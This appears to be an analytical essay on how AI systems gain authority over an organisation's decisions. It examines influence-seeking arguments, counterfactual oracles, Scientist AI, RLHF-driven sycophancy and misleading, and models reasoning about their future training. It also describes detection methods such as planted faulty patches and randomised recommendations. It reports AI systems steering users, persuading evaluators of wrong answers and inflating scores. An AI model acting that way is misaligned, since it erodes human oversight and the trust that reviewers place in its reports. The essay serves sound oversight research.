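The weight α, from 0 to 1, measures how much authority the AI has. At each step, the organisation uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the state of the world, such as whether a market is calm or heading for a crash. It then chooses α by weighing expected gains against risk. One penalty grows when beliefs are uncertain, when they have just shifted sharply, or when a mistake would do serious damage.

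In Dixon's simulations, the rule gave a good AI more authority and a failing one less. With an AI that broke down partway, the mixed portfolio grew by 5.6% a year, while the AI alone lost 2.5%. With an excellent AI, the mixed portfolio grew by 6.1% and the AI alone by 8.9%, so limiting the AI's authority reduced growth by almost three percentage points a year. Out of six rules, Dixon's came first overall and a fixed α came last. But the comparison partly used an objective much like the one Dixon's rule is designed to maximise. On investment performance alone, Dixon's rule tied with a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence. In a replay of real market data, improving the AI's evidence raised its authority from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the portfolio's return relative to its risk fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

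Dixon only partly keeps the AI from supplying the evidence for its own authority. The AI can't gain authority just by reporting more confidence, because reported confidence has no effect on its own. Reliability comes from a history of validated results. However, the AI also supplies probabilities for the possible states of the world, which are used directly in Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two equally likely states with equal losses. If the AI gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the penalty on delegation is 0.99 times the loss. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the penalty falls to 0.43 times the loss, before anyone knows whether the AI was right. An overconfident AI could therefore gain authority for a while, until its validation history reflected its errors.

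An AI system's track record is easier to collect in finance than in software engineering. Market prices show roughly what a rejected trade would have earned, so a trading firm can learn even from recommendations it didn't follow. An engineer who rejects a patch has no comparable data on how it would have performed.

### The cost of never learning from experience

A team that ignored track records would review the ten-thousandth change to page text exactly as it reviewed the first, using up attention that reviewers should give to the payments code. Zhang and Zhang similarly argue that permissions that never widen eventually stop a useful agent from finishing its work or bring back constant confirmation requests.

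Treating the worst plausible rate as the real one can also lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that conservative 95% limits may backfire when people use them in further calculations, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". Suppose thousands of thoroughly checked cases show that a human contractor's library updates are harmful 0.8% of the time, while the AI system has made 300 updates, all clean. A team that compared 0.8% with the system's upper limit of 1% would choose the contractor, but that limit is pessimistic, and more so when the record is short. If the team initially considered every failure rate equally likely, its best estimate for the system after 300 clean updates would be about 0.33%, which favours the system.

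That estimate also depends on the team's assumptions. Another standard starting point meant to be neutral gives 0.17%, about half as much. A candid estimate also has to allow for failures missing from the record. If the record includes only 31% of failures, the first estimate rises to about 1.1%, and the contractor looks better again.

People gain independence on similar evidence. A trainee surgeon operates under supervision, does well, and eventually operates alone, often after far fewer than 300 cases. Her supervisors seldom see how she would handle the rarest emergencies, and they can't be sure they noticed every mistake. Dismissing the same kind of evidence merely because it concerns an AI system would be inconsistent.

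Shajari argues that a track record is only part of what makes people trustworthy at work. Employees also have supervisors, professional duties and colleagues who must countersign, and they can lose their jobs or reputations. An experienced employee may decline to take a permitted action when the circumstances look wrong. Organisations can build some of these protections, such as a second approval, into software, but they can't assume that an agent has professional judgement.

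One advantage of an AI system's record over a surgeon's is its size. The shop's system makes 3,000 proposals in three months, and a vendor could combine records from thousands of customers. If thorough checks found no failures in 3,000 changes, the failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. But a surgeon is still the same person next year, whereas a team that changed the system's model would have to decide how much of the old record still counts.

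## Whether the system needs a goal of its own

A system could gain autonomy through any of these routes without having autonomy as a goal. Whether it has that goal still matters to the team, because the remedy depends on the cause. A well-rested engineer catches more bad patches, but rest for the engineer wouldn't stop a system with that goal from looking for other ways to get them approved.

### Aim, training and drift

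Suppose that by December the shop's engineer approves nearly every patch, and the team has exempted library updates from review. This could have come about in three ways:

- Aim: the system chose its proposals and descriptions because they would make the team rely on it more.
- Training: the vendor rewarded outputs that people approved of, so the system writes reassuring descriptions regardless of what they lead to.
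- Drift: the system only sent useful patches, while the team grew busier and more trusting.

Claude Code's change of default, which followed from users' impatience with harmless requests, looks like drift. The three causes predict different things:

| Cause | Where slanted descriptions would appear | What would happen if a new form left no room for reassuring wording |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mostly in proposals that affect the system's own freedom | The system would try something else |
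| Training | In any proposal like those that people rewarded | The slant would disappear, at least until further training |
| Drift | Nowhere, except by accident | Review would keep loosening |

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a statistical sign of intention is a system reliably bringing about an outcome it would almost never reach without aiming for it. By that standard, an exemption for library updates is very weak evidence of an aim, because busy teams grant such exemptions anyway. It would be more suspicious if a system obtained access to the customer database from one team after another, even though each had good reasons to refuse.

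A system's aim is hard to separate from its training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call a trained system's goal "a kind of fiction". A system that isn't trained further once people are using it receives no more rewards, but it still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. They think it is reasonable to treat a system as an agent with a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour well. On this view, the shop's system "wants approval" if it finds new ways to win approval after the form changes.

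A goal can also come from someone else. In the trial with professional analysts, the agent's preferences were assigned by coin flip, and the agent still moved most decisions toward them.

### The argument that it would seek influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most AI systems that only answer questions would have a motive to manipulate their users and so gain more control over the world. For a proposal-only system, an argument of this kind needs four premises:

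1. The system's outputs affect what people decide.
2. Training selected the system for its effects on people or the world.
3. More freedom would help it to produce those effects.
4. Nothing corrects this tendency in time.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since nobody would pay for proposals that never affected decisions. The best reply is that it proves very little, because a barometer also affects decisions and has no goal. The premise shows only that the system has a means of influence, so any argument that it also has a motive must rest on the other premises.

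Premise 2 is false of some systems. In ordinary supervised learning, a system learns to match labels that don't depend on its answers. A program that learns from a million old card payments, each already marked as fraudulent or legitimate, can't improve its score by influencing anyone. Everitt and colleagues add that such a system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they do once people use it. This exception rarely covers commercial assistants, because vendors usually train them further on people's ratings or on the results of their work.

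The main objection to premise 3 is that a system may care only about its current task. If its reward depends on one patch, it gains nothing from permissions it would receive next month. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on this in a design they call a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. They require each reward to depend on a single answer, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together, like the three patches that disabled the shop's refund check.

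Longer tasks weaken this objection. Suppose a vendor rewards a system for how much work it completes in a week, and each approval delays it by ten minutes. If it persuades the team on Monday to exempt 100 of that week's changes from review, it saves nearly 17 hours. The extra freedom helps it complete the current task, so it has a reason to seek that freedom even if it has no goal beyond that week.

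One objection to premise 4 is that people do correct AI systems. If customers complained that a system kept pushing for exemptions, its vendor could penalise the pushing in the next round of training. But customers would first have to notice the pushing and dislike it. When AI advisers secretly steered people towards inferior products, most of those people still called the advisers helpful.

The argument is therefore fairly strong for a system that learns from people's approval over long tasks but weak for one that learns to predict from fixed data. Most work on removing the motive has focused on premise 2.

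### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a system that only makes predictions can benefit from influencing the world, if a prediction can help bring about the outcome it describes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company goes bankrupt, perhaps only because of the prediction, and the system is scored as fully accurate.

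The same could happen in the shop. If the system predicts that the team will abandon the old checkout page by spring, engineers may stop maintaining it, and by spring the page could then work so badly that the team has to abandon it.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system may have an incentive to influence something if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. (They first delete any information that couldn't improve the system's decision.) It has the ability to influence that thing if a chain leads there from the system's answer. For an ordinary question-answering system, the relevant part of the diagram is:

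answer → state of the world → reward

The system can change the world through the people who read its answers, and it may have an incentive to do so because its reward depends on the facts. A designer can make the system safer by removing either connection, but removing one permanently would make it useless. Answers can't help anyone if nobody ever reads them, and the system has no incentive to answer correctly if its reward never depends on the facts.

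### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke get around this by cutting one arrow at a time. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question, and it answers.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. This happens only occasionally.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
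4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's prediction. S is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the value it expects. One example is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. The score counts only when the answer is hidden, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

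| Situation | Can the answer change the world? | Does the state of the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |

The oracle has an incentive to influence the world only when its answer is hidden from people, and then it has no way to act on that incentive.

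Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody reads the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads the prediction. If people read a prediction of 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. It still made errors on the predictions people read, because reading them changed the profits. For instance, Company 1 would earn 32.5 after a public prediction of 25.

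An oracle rewarded for its public predictions could remove that error, but only by using its own influence. Its best prediction for company 20 would be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual design allows some public inaccuracy so that the oracle has no reason to use its influence this way. The experiment shows which predictions the reward favours, but a network this small couldn't scheme, so it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a much more capable system.

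The design also has practical limits. The automatic scoring has to resist manipulation, and when the oracle's answer is hidden, someone has to find out the true answer, for example by testing whether a medical treatment works. People cannot ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

The vendor could hide one patch in a hundred from the engineer, install it on a copy of the shop, and reward the system for how well the copy runs. The engineer's approval of the other 99 wouldn't affect the reward, so the system would have no incentive to write persuasive descriptions. But it would also have no incentive to write helpful ones, and problems that don't show up on the copy wouldn't lower its reward.

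### Scientist AI

A more ambitious proposal is to train a powerful system that never develops goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world without acting in it or trying to please people.

They accept that an oracle's answers would still influence users, who act in the world, so it could count as an indirect agent. If it aimed for long-term accuracy, it might try to make the world more predictable. If each of several predictions would come true once announced, even a system with no preference about the outcome would in effect be choosing between futures. They suggest asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, much as with a counterfactual oracle, and having a second copy of the system judge whether the answer is safe to release.

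The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues develops the central component, the Predictor. Most of its training data would record who said what. If an engineer named Ana once wrote that a patch was safe, the data would contain "Ana wrote that the patch is safe" rather than "the patch is safe". The Predictor has to estimate the probability that the patch is safe, treating its safety as one possible explanation for what Ana wrote. This is meant to teach it to infer what is true instead of imitating what people say, including what they say about their own goals.

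Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data and starting assumptions. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers can't reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor based on what its answers lead to. For example, they can't choose between two saved versions by checking which did better after release. The Predictor may still predict the consequences of its answers, and developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run.

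Bengio and colleagues give an example in which many different predictions would be self-fulfilling. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast sets the odds. Any forecast between a 25% and a 75% chance of moving up will be correct. A Predictor with a goal could therefore steer the number towards, say, +5 without making a wrong forecast. A fully consequence-invariant Predictor couldn't do this, because it has to treat up and down symmetrically, so any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

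### What the 2026 safety bound proves

A real Predictor would only approximate the perfect reasoner, so training might still produce a dangerous one. The paper puts a guardrail around the Predictor, which withholds any answer that the Predictor itself expects to raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise those odds above an agreed limit, compared with never answering. The main theorem states:

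chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definitions of R and C group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by how far they are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. With made-up figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance would be at most one in a million.

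The proof is short. If no band has a dangerous share above C × R, the overall share can't be above it either. This bound matters only if C and R are small, which the paper argues but does not prove.

The argument is that C should be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours the dangerous Predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the Predictor as its guardrail. If each user has 100 safety-critical exchanges, the Predictor has to wrongly judge 10,000 exchanges safe for this harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

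Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be far larger. A Predictor that can't recognise slow emotional manipulation might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and then the share could be close to 1%. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but couldn't on their own establish that it is small.

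The theorem leaves out several other dangers:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- agents that someone builds on top of a Predictor
- several Predictors that interact.

It also needs a separate assumption about the ideal Predictor, because answers that each pass the guardrail could still add up to too much harm. Bengio and colleagues say someone must check or assume this doesn't happen for the harm in question.

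This assumption is particularly doubtful for gradual gains in autonomy. Suppose the harm to avoid is that the shop's team stops checking its software. A perfectly honest Predictor could make that more likely just by being right so often that nobody bothers to check. It wouldn't need to make coordinated errors, so their rarity offers no protection. Consequence-invariant training is a plausible defence against aim, and against training that rewards influence, but it does nothing to prevent drift.

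### Training by approval

Vendors train most current assistants differently, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The best-known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that people who rate answers prefer sycophantic ones to correct ones a significant share of the time.

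A small bias in the ratings can become a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies an idealised version of RLHF, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In the standard formula for that case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

original probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model originally agrees with users half the time, and agreement earns just 0.1 more reward than disagreement. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 88% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

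The two papers differ on how easy sycophancy is to fix. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate it, because judgments of which answer is better mix up quality with agreeableness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calls the fix relatively straightforward if a detector can reliably recognise agreement, because training can then penalise it. Both could be right, since a penalty is not just more preference data. The harder problem is to penalise agreement without losing the other benefits of the training or teaching the model to disagree with people who are right.

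Sycophancy wouldn't always give the shop's system more freedom. If the engineer suspects that library updates no longer need review, the system will tend to agree, and she will exempt them sooner. If she distrusts the system, it will tend to agree that she should keep reviewing everything. A system that aimed at more freedom would argue with her instead.

### Convincing wrong answers

Training by approval is more worrying if it makes wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. When the researchers rewarded models based on an imperfect measure of correctness, human evaluators approved more answers, including more wrong ones.

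To find out whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models on correctness alone, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and mistaken approvals increased much less than under the imperfect reward. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, taught the models to persuade.

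Rewarding correctness had different side effects in the two tasks. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. In question answering, nothing rewarded good explanations, so they were generally unconvincing and evaluators often answered "unsure". A vendor that rewarded the shop's system only for patches that pass tests might get better patches with worse descriptions.

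The models in that experiment are old, and developers have since changed their training methods. Mitchell and colleagues note that the industry is moving from human feedback towards feedback from other AI models, and towards models that learn from their own outputs. This shift could make models less likely to exploit tired people, but it also gives people fewer chances to correct them.

### Approvals as training data

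Training on tired people's approvals, which Mitchell and colleagues warn about, could in turn make review worse. Suppose the vendor treats each approval in the shop as a sign of success and trains the system on it. The system can describe a patch at length, with its risks, or in two confident sentences. These invented approval rates show what might happen:

| Description | Engineer rested | Engineer tired |
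|---|---|---|
| Long, with risks | 95% | 85% |
| Short and confident | 90% | 99% |

If the engineer is tired during a tenth of her reviews, the long description is approved 94% of the time and the short one 91%, so training favours the long one. If she is tired during half of them, the long description is approved 90% of the time and the short one 94.5%, so training favours the short one. She then sees fewer warnings, which gives her less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it and without the system having a goal.

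One objection is that people can give low ratings to outputs that undermine their oversight, and training will then correct the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people often prefer fluent, confident and agreeable outputs, even when these make them less sceptical. They would allow training on approvals only if developers check the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. Their reply is plausible, but they present the loop as a possibility and haven't measured it in a real product. The loop also depends on vendors training on their customers' approvals. If the shop's vendor doesn't, the engineer can still approve bad patches when tired, but those approvals can't change how the system writes.

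### Reasoning about future training

Some models have begun to reason about training. Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions will shape future models. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers wanted, but the researchers warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals. OpenAI has also described an internal model that sometimes considered how training might favour one forecast over another.

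This weakens the objection that a system cares only about its current task. A developer can make each reward depend on a single answer, but that doesn't guarantee the system will ignore what comes later. However, these models were considering how training would change behaviour, and GLM-5.3 did so only occasionally. That is quite different from trying to obtain more permissions.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, training can produce something close to an aim that the developers never intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. With such measurements, a vendor might learn why its system had started to argue for exemptions, and change the reward before the habit spread.

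## How to detect these influences

If the shop's engineer approves nearly every patch, the team could ask whether the system is trying to bring this about, and how often her decisions depend on what the system favours.

The system's effect on her choices is easier to establish than its intent. Suppose the shop can either update its payments library or replace it, and she picks the update after reading the system's case for it. The team doesn't need to know why the system argued for the update to measure its effect. It can let a coin flip decide which option the system argues for, repeat this over many decisions, and compare her choices. As in the trial with professional analysts, any difference beyond chance comes from what the system wrote. The coin flip is also independent of the system's reasons, so the comparison works equally well whether the system has an aim, its training rewarded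 persuasive writing, or she is in a hurry and accepts whatever it suggests.

The team can judge from the size of the effect how much real authority the system has. A large effect isn't necessarily harmful, since an engineer ought to follow good advice, and the team can't tell from the size which remedy to choose.

Asking people whether a system affected them works badly. Few of the analysts in the coin-flip trial mentioned their agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods for people without consulting them. In two of the four runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on a weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model. Of 28 people who had both models in different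 runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one.

### Randomising what the system favours

Suppose the team measures the engineer's flip rate over 200 decisions, and the coin tosses assign the system to favour option A in 100 of them and option B in the other 100. If she chooses A 75 times when the system favours A and 35 times when it favours B, her flip rate is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

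This test shows how easily the system could sway her. In ordinary use it might sway her less, because it may usually recommend the option she would have chosen anyway. To measure its ordinary influence, the team can let the system write its recommendation as usual, then flip a coin to decide whether she sees it or only a neutral list of the options. The system finishes writing before the coin flip, so it has no cue for treating the tested decisions differently.

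A similar test can detect agenda control. For a random half of the decisions, a colleague adds an option that the system didn't propose. If the engineer picks the added option in 30% of those decisions, the system's shortlist probably determined the outcome of about 30% of the others.

Randomising works poorly for rare decisions, which include the most important ones. The team may consider a new exemption from review only a few times a year. With ten such decisions in each group, the margin of error could be as wide as 44 percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues had the same problem because each of their analysts made only one final recommendation.

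The test adds little reading, but when a coin flip assigns the system's preference, the system sometimes argues for an option it wouldn't have picked. The team should therefore use only options the team would be happy with, and tell the engineer that such tests happen, but not when.

### Planting known bad proposals

The team can measure the catch rate by slipping faulty patches into the queue and counting how many the engineer rejects. This is the best test of reviewers' habits. It also helps to correct the system's track record, because it lets the team estimate how many harmful changes get past review.

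If she catches a share c of the bad proposals and the team plants n of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

With a true catch rate of 40%, this gives:

| Plants | Margin of error | Likely result | Extra review at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 26% to 54% | 8 hours |
| 200 | 7 points | 33% to 47% | 33 hours |
| 500 | 4 points | 36% to 44% | 83 hours |

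Using ten times as many plants cuts the margin of error only to about a third. Fifty plants are enough to show that she isn't catching the 80% the team had assumed, but not to distinguish 40% from 50%. Detecting a decline is harder because both measurements are uncertain. If her catch rate fell from 40% to 30% between January and June, two batches of 50 would probably not reveal it, since the margin of error on the difference is 19 points. Two batches of 500 would reduce that margin to 6 points.

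Planting 500 faulty patches in one month would also distort the test, because faulty patches would make up 35% of the queue instead of 2%, and people may look harder when they keep finding faults. Planting 50 a month for ten months would distort it less, but the result would be an average over a period in which the reviewer's habits might change.

A planted faulty patch needs a description as convincing as the system's own, or the test will measure only whether the reviewer notices obvious faults. Another AI model could write these descriptions. If a random half of the planted patches came with only a list of changes, the team could also see how many faulty patches get through because of a persuasive description. The deployment program should discard any planted patch the reviewer approves, so that approving it does no damage.

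*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a similar test in medicine, a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 doctors could consult an AI on six written cases. For half the doctors, three of the AI's suggestions contained planted errors. These doctors averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate suggestions. Including the second group let the researchers measure how much the bad advice lowered scores.

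Planted patches cover only the faults that someone thought to plant. An engineer may catch 90% of planted double charges and still miss most security holes. Planted patches also provide no information about the fixes that the system never proposed.

### Reviewers who recognise the plants

After a few months, the engineer may recognise planted patches by their style. Suppose she recognises 30% of them and rejects those automatically, but catches only 13.6% of the faulty patches she believes are real, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. Her measured catch rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.136, or about 40%. Planting more patches would narrow the margin of error around 40%, but the estimate would still be far above her true rate of 13.6%.

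The team can check for this by planting harmless patches in the same style. If she rejects 1% of ordinary good patches but 31% of the harmless plants, she is recognising about 30% of plants. Her real catch rate is then about (0.395 − 0.3) / 0.7, or 13.6%. This correction assumes that harmless and faulty plants are equally easy to recognise.

It also helps to reuse bugs that the shop once had, have several people write the planted patches, and wait until the end of the month to reveal which ones they were. An engineer who knows that some patches are planted may read everything more carefully. That benefits the shop, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the planting continues.

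### Recording a view first

Before opening a proposal, the engineer could read a one-line statement of the problem and write down what she would do, or that she doesn't know. The team could then compare her note with her decision. If she changes her mind much more often when the proposal conflicts with her note than when it matches, the difference measures how strongly the system's arguments affect her.

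The "don't know" answers are useful too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always decline. The questions were designed to elicit wrong advice from the AI. Access to this advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they requested it or simply saw it on the screen. People with access answered correctly about one-third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident. An engineer who reads the proposal first may therefore never notice that she had no basis for judging it.

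People can also rely less on an AI when they decide before seeing its suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people. Designs that forced people to think for themselves, including one that had them decide first, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

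Writing notes isn't complete protection, since most of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when their agent disagreed. The system also still chooses the problems, because the engineer writes notes only about those that reach the queue.

### A second analysis without the system

To check for selected evidence, a colleague can redo a random sample of the system's analyses from the raw data, without using the system. For example, she might recalculate the share of library updates that caused harm, deciding for herself what counts as harm.

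Two competent people may disagree even if neither uses AI. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of many research teams' work on the same data about immigration and support for social policy, which found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major source of the differences between their results. The shop therefore needs a baseline for how often people agree without the system. If two colleagues without it agree on 80% of decisions, but the engineer with it and a colleague without it agree on only 60%, the 20-point gap is a better measure of the system's effect than the 40% disagreement.

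A second AI system would be cheaper, but the evidence is mixed on whether it would be neutral. Miao and colleagues found that agents given opposing beliefs in their instructions tended to report opposite results about immigration. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reports no detectable shift in average results when two coding agents studying the same subject were given an anti-immigration belief. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment each tried 100 statistical models before choosing one, which gave their beliefs more opportunities to affect the outcome.

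If the second system uses the same model as the first, the two may agree because they share a preference. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this could make even AI safety reviews less independent. But human analysts who worked without AI in the coin-flip trial were slower and made more serious errors, so when an analyst disagrees with the system, someone has to investigate before blaming the system.

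### Fixing tests and reporting rules in advance

Before the system starts work on a class of patches, the team can write down which tests each patch must pass, how many times each test must run, and what counts as a failure. An automatic log that the system can't edit then records every run. If the system stops early or reports only its best run, anyone can find the discrepancy.

The team can also use its own fixed set of tests to estimate how much the system's choice of tests makes patches look better. Suppose 98% of patches pass the tests the system chooses, but only 91% of the same patches pass the team's tests. The seven-point gap suggests the size of the effect, whether the system's choices come from habit or strategy.

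Scientists can still depart from an analysis plan they have registered, but registration lets readers find out. In *Agentic Path Maps*, for example, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) removed extreme values, which they had not planned to do, and disclosed the change.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing an agent's honesty by giving it impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and checking whether it admits that it couldn't do them. They also suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions, as Yang and colleagues did for coding agents.

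Fixed tests don't cover risks that nobody listed. If the team forgets to test refunds, a patch can pass every test and still break refunds. The tests also take work to maintain. A system that optimises for passing them may neglect everything else, so the team might keep a few tests secret from it.

### Following up rejected and unmade proposals

The shop's log doesn't record outcomes for rejected patches, which is the selective labels problem. Each month, the team could run 20 rejected patches on a copy of the shop. These should be drawn at random, because the engineer might otherwise choose patches she already had doubts about rejecting. If 12 of the 20 work well, she is probably rejecting many good patches, although the margin of error for such a small sample is about 21 percentage points.

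Rereading the rejected patches would be easier than running them, but less informative. *rTaste* (2026) notes that people's judgments of research ideas can change after someone tries them. In that study, AI agents read a recent paper and propose five inexpensive experiments, and the researchers compare the agents' expectations with the outcome of every proposal. The shop could run all the small patches and make the same comparison, but large ones might take too long to run.

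Proposals the system never made are harder to sample because no list of them exists. A colleague could examine randomly chosen parts of the software and customer complaints without looking at the queue. Suppose she finds 20 problems, and the system has already raised 12 of them. That suggests it raises about 60% of such problems. If it raised 90 last quarter, there were probably about 150 in total (90 / 0.6), so about 60 never reached the queue. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

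The estimate assumes that she and the system find problems independently. If both tend to overlook the same obscure ones, the true total is higher. The team may learn more from the eight problems the system missed than from the estimate, especially if they all concern a part of the shop that the system habitually labels "cosmetic".

This is the most direct way to detect agenda control, but also one of the most labor-intensive. A colleague might need several days to find 20 problems by hand.

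### A second system on the other side

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one successfully. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on questions about texts that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

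Each of those questions had a correct answer, and the text contained evidence for it. A dispute over whether a patch breaks refunds is similar. An opposing system could point out that nobody tested refunds, which would also reveal selective reporting. But when the shop is choosing between two defensible libraries, there may be no lie to refute, and the engineer may follow whichever system argues better.

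To find out whether the opposing case helps, the team can include it in a random half of the decisions and compare flip rates. If the flip rate is 60 points without it and 25 with it, much of the system's influence came from arguing unopposed. However, the engineer has to read about twice as much, which could tire her, and both systems may overlook a third option.

One system could argue both sides, but it might argue weakly for the option it disfavours. Asking for a neutral comparison first takes even less effort, and it almost eliminated biased recommendations in the flight-booking tests by Maier and colleagues.

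If another AI reviews the proposals, the team needs to know how easily one AI can sway another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes an environment for testing this. Two research agents work on different approaches to the same problem, and one can influence the other only through findings it posts to a shared forum. It chooses which results to report and how promising to make its own approach sound. Any influence therefore comes from selective reporting and argument, not from technical interference with the other agent's work.

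### Looking inside the system

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can provide evidence of intent, which tests that measure effects can't. By reading it, Epoch AI's researchers learned that two models knew their reruns would inflate their scores, and Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered its future training.

But reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that a system has no influence. A system that writes favourable descriptions of its patches out of habit may never reason about the engineer who approves them, and if she approves them because she is tired, its reasoning won't show that. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

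Interpretability research studies what the parts of a neural network compute. In principle, it could show whether a system compared two libraries before recommending one, or whether it was predicting the engineer's reaction as it wrote. That would help distinguish an aim from a habit, but it wouldn't show whether the engineer's decision changed. The shop probably can't use it, because customers of commercial models rarely have access to the models' internals.

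### Outside evaluators

Vendors do have that access and can share it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

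OpenAI made a broader set of agreements a month later. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

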